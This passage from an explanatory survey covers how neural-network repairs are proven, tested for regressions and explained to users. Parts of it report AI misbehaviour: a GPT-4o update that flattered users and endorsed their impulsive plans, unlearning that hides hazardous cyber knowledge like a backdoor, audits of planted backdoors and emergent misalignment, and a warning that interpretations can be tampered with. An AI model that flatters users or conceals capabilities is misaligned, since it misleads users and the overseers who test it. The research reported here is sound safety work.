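3. Build a switch $g(x)$ that equals 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it.
4. Add the patch

$$h(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(p(x)+Kg(x)-K\big)-\text{ReLU}\big(-p(x)+Kg(x)-K\big)$$

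The constant $K$ is at least as large as the maximum of $|p(x)|$. It cancels where $g$ is 1, so the patch equals $p(x)$. Where $g$ is 0, both terms are zero and the original output is unchanged. If the switch is steep enough, regions that don't border the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring regions that were correct remain correct.

In the one-unit example, $p(x)=-\frac13(x-1)$ gives the same repaired line as before. The two methods differ in larger networks, where a unit that is on in the faulty region is usually on in many other regions. Changing that unit's weights affects all of them, whereas REASSURE changes only the faulty region and a thin strip around it.

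Such a narrow repair may not reach similar cases. Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier on 100 pictures it had misread from a test set of 10,000. Accuracy on that set rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, and the 100 repaired pictures account for the whole gain. The results for 10, 20 and 50 pictures follow the same pattern. On balance, the repairs corrected no other digits, presumably because two pictures of the same digit rarely fall into the same region.

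*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), which presents a competing method, also found that REASSURE made the network perform significantly worse inside the repaired regions. An output can meet a safety limit without being useful. The competing method, however, guarantees its constraints only for the repaired samples.

### What the experiments achieved

Sotoudeh and Thakur's hardest test concerned SqueezeNet, an image classifier that got only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult photographs right. They tried to correct all 752 by changing a single layer, testing each of ten layers in turn. They succeeded with seven, proved that it was impossible with two, and ran out of time on one. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points, compared with 13.4 to 15.4 points for fine-tuning. But they picked that layer by its result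 on the same ordinary photographs, so the 5.3 figure is somewhat optimistic. Repairing that layer took eight and a half minutes, but trying all the layers in sequence took over four hours.

For handwritten digits, the repaired model had to give the right answer on every blend of a clear picture and its foggy version, from no fog to full fog. With 100 such pairs, the guarantee held for all the blends. Accuracy on new foggy digits rose from 19.5% to between 62% and 66%, depending on the layer repaired. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings reached 79.5% and lost about as much accuracy on clear digits as the guaranteed repair did, but with other settings it lost 31 points. The proof made the repair more dependable, but the repair did not generalise better than well-tuned fine-tuning.

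The third network advises pilots how to avoid a collision. It takes five numbers as input, but the software that lists linear regions could handle only two dimensions in a network of this size. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. After the repair, 290 of 5,466 known violations outside these slices remained. Fine-tuning left only 216, but it also introduced errors in 650 of 5,466 cases that had been right, while the provable repair introduced none.

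Fu and Li used a simpler version of this network, with three inputs, and repaired all 87 regions that violated a rule about aircraft approaching from the left. The repair did not make any correct region violate the mirror-image rule for aircraft approaching from the right. For AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, describing a region of pictures would have taken too many inequalities, so they attached the patch to a later layer, which added about 500,000 weights. They could then guarantee that the network's output would stay the same for activations at that layer far from the repaired ones, but they could not guarantee this for pictures far from the repaired ones.

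*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither a second copy nor an added patch, and reports better generalisation than either earlier method.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, contain functions that are not made of flat pieces. But their last layer is usually linear, so its outputs depend linearly on its weights even without a second copy. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) uses this to correct how models classify photographs with added fog, snow, frost or brightness. For each photograph, the linear programme requires the right label to score higher than every other label.

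Nawas and colleagues' main improvement is to change only the weights of labels that occur in the failure cases, such as "traffic light" and "street sign". For 700 photographs, this cut the computing time from almost eight hours to under five minutes. The largest repair covered 10,000 photographs. The approach was far less successful on ResNet152, an older type of network, where correcting 2,000 photographs reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. Nawas and colleagues don't know why the method works better on transformers.

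These results leave out an important side effect. The researchers measured generalisation on bad-weather photographs of the repaired labels, and the drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs of all labels. If the repair caused the model to mislabel other objects in fog as traffic lights, the model could still do well on both tests. Testing it on foggy photographs of other objects would reveal this.

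*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs the layer before the last one in BERT and in DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. The texts are film reviews and pairs of sentences, altered slightly to fool the model. Because a non-linear function follows this layer, the researchers treat its effect as linear for a small step, solve for the best change and repeat. The guarantee depends on this approximation, so they check the repaired network directly. It classified all the failure cases correctly, as well as all the inputs they had chosen to protect. Accuracy on other inputs still fell by about 6 to 15 points, and it fell almost to zero when no inputs were protected.

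Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, appears to be the largest model repaired with such a guarantee. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur took 200 sentences from film reviews that Qwen had misjudged and a larger model had judged correctly. They changed Qwen's weights to guarantee that its feature attribution for each sentence closely matched the larger model's. Every attribution met this condition, and accuracy on other reviews rose by about two points. Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO met fewer than 40% of the conditions on individual words.

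| Network | Weights | What the guarantee covers | Time | Accuracy elsewhere (points) | Gain on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 727,626 | 752 photographs | 8.5 minutes | -5.3 | Not tested |
| Digit classifier, second layer | 88,010 | All blends of 100 clear and foggy pairs | 11 minutes | -2.4 | +42.9 points |
| Collision avoidance, five inputs | 13,350 | Ten slices | 21 seconds | 0 | 95% of other violations fixed |
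| Collision avoidance, three inputs | About 3,000 | 87 regions | 2.5 seconds | -0.1 | Not tested |
| AlexNet | About 60 million | 50 photographs | Not given | -1.8 | Not tested |
| ViT-L/32, a vision transformer | Not given | 10,000 photographs | 52 minutes | -0.02 | +31.7 points |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | Not given | 108 failures, 800 protected texts | Not given | -6.8 | +46.7 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | Attributions for 200 sentences | 32 minutes | +2.2 | Not tested |

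The guarantees in the table get weaker as the networks get larger. They cover infinitely many inputs for the collision-avoidance networks, but most of the transformer guarantees cover only a finite list of inputs.

### How much safety a proof provides

For a finite list of inputs, a proof adds little to a test, because anyone can run the repaired model on the 10,000 photographs and check the results. Nawas and colleagues even count ordinary fine-tuning as provable repair if it continues until every listed image is correct. The linear programme is still useful because it keeps the change small and can sometimes show that no repair exists, but it doesn't predict how the model will handle a photograph outside the list. *RepTran* (2026), which presents a competing search method, also objects that fixing the listed cases does not by itself guarantee generalisation.

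Guaranteeing a repair for similar cases requires a formal definition of "similar". Hsu and colleagues prove that each repaired answer holds under any sufficiently small change in the activations that enter the repaired layer. The proof does not cover rewording, because replacing even one word in a review can change those activations a lot. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents an earlier method that also makes BERT's answers robust to small changes around given inputs.

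The definition is easier in some cases. Unfair treatment of individuals, for instance, often means that a model's answer changes when only a protected attribute such as gender changes. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) can therefore bound the model's outputs over a set of inputs around each biased case. A doctor's complaint about asthma has a similar form if patient records are tables. Changing "asthma" from no to yes must not lower the predicted risk, whatever the other attributes are. If the records are free text, nobody can write down inequalities that pick out every description of a patient with asthma.

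Guarantees about explanations have additional weaknesses. Tao and Thakur's edit fixes the attributions for 200 sentences, but the model may rely on quite different words in a review outside that set. A network can also meet the condition on its attributions and still use a spurious feature, as with the gradient penalty. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use their method to tamper with a model's interpretation.

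People can also make mistakes in applying a sound method. Fu and Li illustrate REASSURE with the network $y=\text{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1)+\text{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$, whose output must stay between 0 and 2. Their correction, $-\frac12x_1-\frac12x_2$, lowers the output from 0 to -0.3 at the corner of the region where $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=0.4$, which breaks the rule. This mistake doesn't invalidate the theorem, because a linear programme with both limits would have excluded the correction.

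Researchers who work on provable repair have a reasonable reply to much of this. Sotoudeh and Thakur treat generalisation and preserved behaviour as requirements separate from correctness on the listed cases, and they measure both. They compare their method with fine-tuning, which guarantees nothing, even on the listed cases, and can do great damage if the settings are poor. Nawas and colleagues add that verification tools, which search for inputs that violate a stated rule, can find new failures for the next repair.

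The reply is strongest for systems like collision avoidance, where a few numbers describe every situation and engineers can state the rule in terms of those numbers. If the complaint is that a model gives too much weight to a patient's age, engineers would first have to define precisely what that means.

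## How can a repair be checked and explained afterwards?

Most repairs come without a proof, and a proof covers only the rule that the developer wrote down. The developer therefore has to compare the repaired model with the original case by case, because average accuracy can hide regressions. Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 test cases right, and a repair fixes 40 of its errors but breaks 30 cases that it used to get right. Accuracy still rises from 85% to 86%. That gain may also be due to chance. If a repair were equally likely to fix or break each case it changed, 70 changes would split 40 to 30 or more unevenly about 28% of the time.

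### Counting regressions

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a regression a negative flip and measure the share of test cases affected:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbf 1(\hat y_i^{\text{new}}\ne y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer for case $i$, and $\hat y_i^{\text{old}}$ and $\hat y_i^{\text{new}}$ are the old and new models' answers. In the example, the negative flip rate (NFR) is 3%. To judge whether a rate is high, Yan and colleagues divide it by the rate expected if the two models made their errors independently, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. That gives $0.03/(0.85\times0.14)$, or about 25%, so the repaired model breaks about a quarter as many cases as a model with the same accuracy but independent errors would.

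Retraining a model causes regressions even without a repair. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same images. The two models had almost identical error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of all test images the first was right and the second was wrong. On another dataset, the figure was 7.77% even though both models started from the same pretrained weights. A developer who repairs a model by retraining it should therefore also retrain it once without the repair, to avoid mistaking ordinary variation between training runs for a side effect of the repair.

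To reduce regressions, Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation, which adds a term to the loss for each training example:

$$\big[\alpha+\beta\,\mathbf 1(\hat y^{\text{old}}=y)\big]\cdot\tfrac12\lVert z^{\text{new}}-z^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

The vectors $z$ are the scores each model gives the possible answers before converting those scores into probabilities. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$, training penalizes the new model for differing from the old one on every example, with six times as much weight on examples the old model got right.

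| Update to a classifier with 30.24% errors | New error rate | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Same network, focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Larger network, ordinary training | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Larger network, focal distillation | 26.53% | 2.92% |

This slightly raises the error rate. When each version instead averaged the outputs of 16 networks, regressions fell to 1.70% without raising the error rate, but every prediction needed 16 times the computation. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models reduces regressions as much as averaging their outputs does, and leaves only one network to run.

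These methods could work against a repair. A horse classifier that relies on the photographer's tag classifies the tagged horses correctly, so focal distillation would pull the new model most strongly towards the old scores on those pictures. The developer would have to exempt examples that the old model got right for the wrong reason, and would need a reliable explanation to identify them.

### Errors that users had learned to avoid

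A regression does more harm when it affects cases on which people have learned to trust the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a 95% accurate model to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor knows that the model is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts the wrong predictions.

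They tested this with paid online workers, who had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin made recommendations that were right 80% of the time. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for doing so. A worker who always accepted Marvin's recommendation would break even on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for instance on blue squares.

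Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible, meaning that it introduced no new kind of error. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without an update. For other workers, the update moved the errors to objects on which Marvin had been reliable. They did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

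Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. In the opening example this is 820 out of 850, or 96.5%. When they trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, the score was often far lower. One new classifier for predicting deaths in hospital was better overall (an AUC of 0.77 against 0.68) but kept only 40% of the old one's right answers. Few repairs change a model that much, so 40% is closer to a worst case. Adding a penalty for new errors made updates more compatible, with little loss of performance at first but larger losses as compatibility increased.

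Even a correct repair can mislead people in a way the compatibility score does not measure. A doctor who knows that the pneumonia model underestimates the risk to asthmatics may have got used to raising their scores by hand. If not told about the repair, the doctor will keep raising them and overestimate the risk.

### One shortcut replaced by another

Comparing models case by case reveals only regressions that appear in the test cases. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes a kind of damage that an ordinary test set can easily miss. Earlier repair methods assumed that the training data contain a single spurious feature, or shortcut. The paper introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars from country cars by body shape. In the 8,000 training pictures, the background and an object near the car usually match the type of car, so a model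 can use either instead of the body.

The researchers know the car, background and object in every picture, so they can measure accuracy separately on pictures where only the background is misleading and pictures where only the object is. They found that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other, and saw the same effect in models trained on ImageNet.

| Test pictures (invented figures) | Before the repair | After a repair aimed at the background |
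|---|---|---|
| Background and object both typical | 97% | 95% |
| Only the background misleading | 75% | 90% |
| Only the object misleading | 80% | 65% |

A developer who tested this repair only with changed backgrounds would see a gain of 15 points and miss an equally large loss. Likewise, the pneumonia model began to use wheezing when it lost the asthma attribute. When a repair stops a model from using one clue, the model must rely on something else, and another shortcut may be easier to learn than the valid rule.

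Li, Evtimov and colleagues also propose a method, Last Layer Ensemble, that reduced several shortcuts without this effect. But real data contain shortcuts that nobody has listed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcuts, not that it uses valid features instead. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds that the training data alone are not enough to determine which features are shortcuts, because two causal accounts can fit the same data but imply that different features will stay reliable. It also notes that nobody had a theory of when suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. Until a good theory exists, the developer has to vary every plausible clue separately, including those the repair did not concern.

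### Has the fault gone, or is it hidden?

A model can pass every test for a fault and still contain it. Researchers have examined this most closely for unlearning, or training a model to forget something. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of public models that had been trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with those of the original models. They wanted to find out how the unlearning lowered test scores and whether the knowledge was still there. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the unlearning carried over to new inputs, it seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, a built-in trigger that switches a model to different behaviour.

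A repair may suppress a fault without removing it, and how much this matters depends on the fault. A horse classifier can still represent the photographer's tag without harm, as long as the tag never affects its answers. Hidden knowledge of cyberattacks is more serious because someone may deliberately try to recover it. Hidden faults can also return by accident if later training disables whatever suppresses them. A developer can look for them by repeating the tests with unusual prompts, and again after a little further training on unrelated data. Passing these tests does not prove that the fault is gone, because nobody can try every prompt.

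The reverse can happen too, when a repair restores the right answer but damages the model's ability to use it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a small language model with 1.5 billion weights on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", which replaced the true ones. They then corrected it by training it on the true statements. To test whether the model could use what it had learned, they devised a guessing game:

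1. A board contains eight cities, including the true capital, the false one and six others.
2. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. It does not see the board as a whole or know that there is a game.
3. Each city has its own pattern of seven right answers, and any two patterns differ in four places. A fixed program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer does no harm.

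Game accuracy is the share of boards on which this program picks the true capital. Random picks would score 12.5%. Because the program makes the choice, not the model, the score measures whether the model's seven answers together identify the right city.

After the correction, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but its game accuracy was only 10.8%. A control model that had seen true statements all along, and then received the same further training, scored 88.4%. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions that depend on it. But according to their appendix, game accuracy was between 81% and 94% before the correction, so the correction itself seems to have lowered it.

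The model also did not retain the false capitals internally. The program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The model had become almost unable to answer this kind of question, saying "true" 50% of the time when that was right and 49% of the time when it was wrong. A developer who checked the repair by asking for the capital of France would have missed this problem.

The evidence for this damage comes from three training runs of one small model. When the model had been trained on the false statements alongside the true ones, rather than in place of them, correction lowered game accuracy only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the comparison with the control gave no consistent result. In some other models the control also lost the ability, so the earlier false training can't be the whole cause. But the damage matters to a developer deciding whether to release a repaired model, whatever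 caused it, so the tests should include tasks that use the corrected fact, as well as the questions about logical consequences that edited models often fail.

Tian and Rizoiu also show why searching for the exact words of a fault is a weak check. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 contained claims of arson arrests, but only seven of those 15 gave the number 183, and one briefing put it at 13. A developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false claims.

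### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

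The update had done well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good results, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk before.

The cause OpenAI described resembles the problem of multiple shortcuts. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

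Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the test results were good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. These changes are sensible, but a test for flattery will not catch other faults that nobody expected. The testers' vague unease was the only warning that did not depend on someone having identified the fault beforehand.

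The company also admitted that it had explained the update poorly. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes included too little detail about what had changed.

### Explaining the change to users

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input. For example, a model may give a doctor one diagnosis for a patient and, after an update, a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. The doctor can't assume that the newer answer is better, because an update that improves a model on average may still make it worse for this kind of patient. If two hospitals update their copies separately, a doctor who works at both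 may get different answers on the same day.

Hatherley argues that a model's reasons for a change are much harder to examine than a human expert's, because experts can answer questions about why they changed their minds, even if they often don't volunteer the reason. A single model also affects far more decisions than a single expert, and people tend to defer to automated advice.

Ordinary explanations do not solve the problem, because they describe one version at a time. Hatherley considers three remedies aimed at the change itself.

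| Remedy | What users get | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-factual explanation | The reason why the old version gave one output and the new version another | Only approximates the real change, may inspire false confidence, and takes attention |
| Update card | A summary of changes in accuracy, training data, known errors and biases | Too general to explain a single case, and hard to maintain if updates are frequent |
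| Compatible update | A new version that keeps most of the old one's right answers | May limit improvement, and requires agreement on what the right answers are |

The last requirement is hard to meet in medicine. Doctors have no universally accepted test for sepsis, for instance, so nobody can say for certain which of a model's earlier diagnoses were right. Because all three remedies fall short, Hatherley concludes that readable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

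The pneumonia example supports this view, because in an additive model a bi-factual explanation is exact. The change in a patient's score is the sum of the changes in the separate terms:

$$s'-s=\sum_j\big[f'_j(x_j)-f_j(x_j)\big]$$

If the repair changed the baseline, that change is also part of the sum. For the invented woman with asthma who also wheezes, the score rose from -2.0 to -1.8 after the developer deleted the asthma attribute and refitted the model. This rise is the net result of two changes: asthma no longer lowers her score by 0.6, and wheezing now lowers it by an extra 0.4. An explanation of the new model alone would list wheezing among many other attributes, and readers might not notice anything odd. Comparing the old and new explanations shows that wheezing has taken over most of asthma's effect on her score.

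In a network, the developer would have to compare approximate explanations from before and after the repair, and any difference could come from the explanation tool as easily as from the repair. Still, a developer who made a targeted repair is better placed than Hatherley's doctor. The developer knows which fault the repair addressed and what the change was meant to do, and can put both on an update card along with a list of regressions. The card can't show unintended effects beyond those regressions.

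### Describing the difference between two versions

Several recent tools look for such effects by comparing a network before and after training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made this comparison with a sparse autoencoder and found the toxic persona feature. Shone and Dunlap compare individual neurons instead. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is. A developer can therefore check which texts now activate a changed neuron and what it then contributes.

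Shone and Dunlap tried this on models with planted faults, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. The comparison helped auditors find the hidden behaviour, and some of the methods needed only the weights, so nobody had to guess which prompt would trigger it. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. If this holds for repairs, a developer could describe a change in terms that already apply to the original model. For example, they could say that neurons that detect respiratory disease now raise the predicted risk.

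A developer who has just repaired a model can compare it with the earlier version, which someone looking for a natural fault often can't do. But planted faults like these may be unusually easy to see, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. A careful developer might do this anyway to protect the model's other abilities, which would make the repair harder to describe.

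A description of changed neurons also leaves out how many people the change affects. Even if the respiratory neurons now raise the predicted risk as described, a hospital still needs a case-by-case comparison to know which patients' predictions have become worse.
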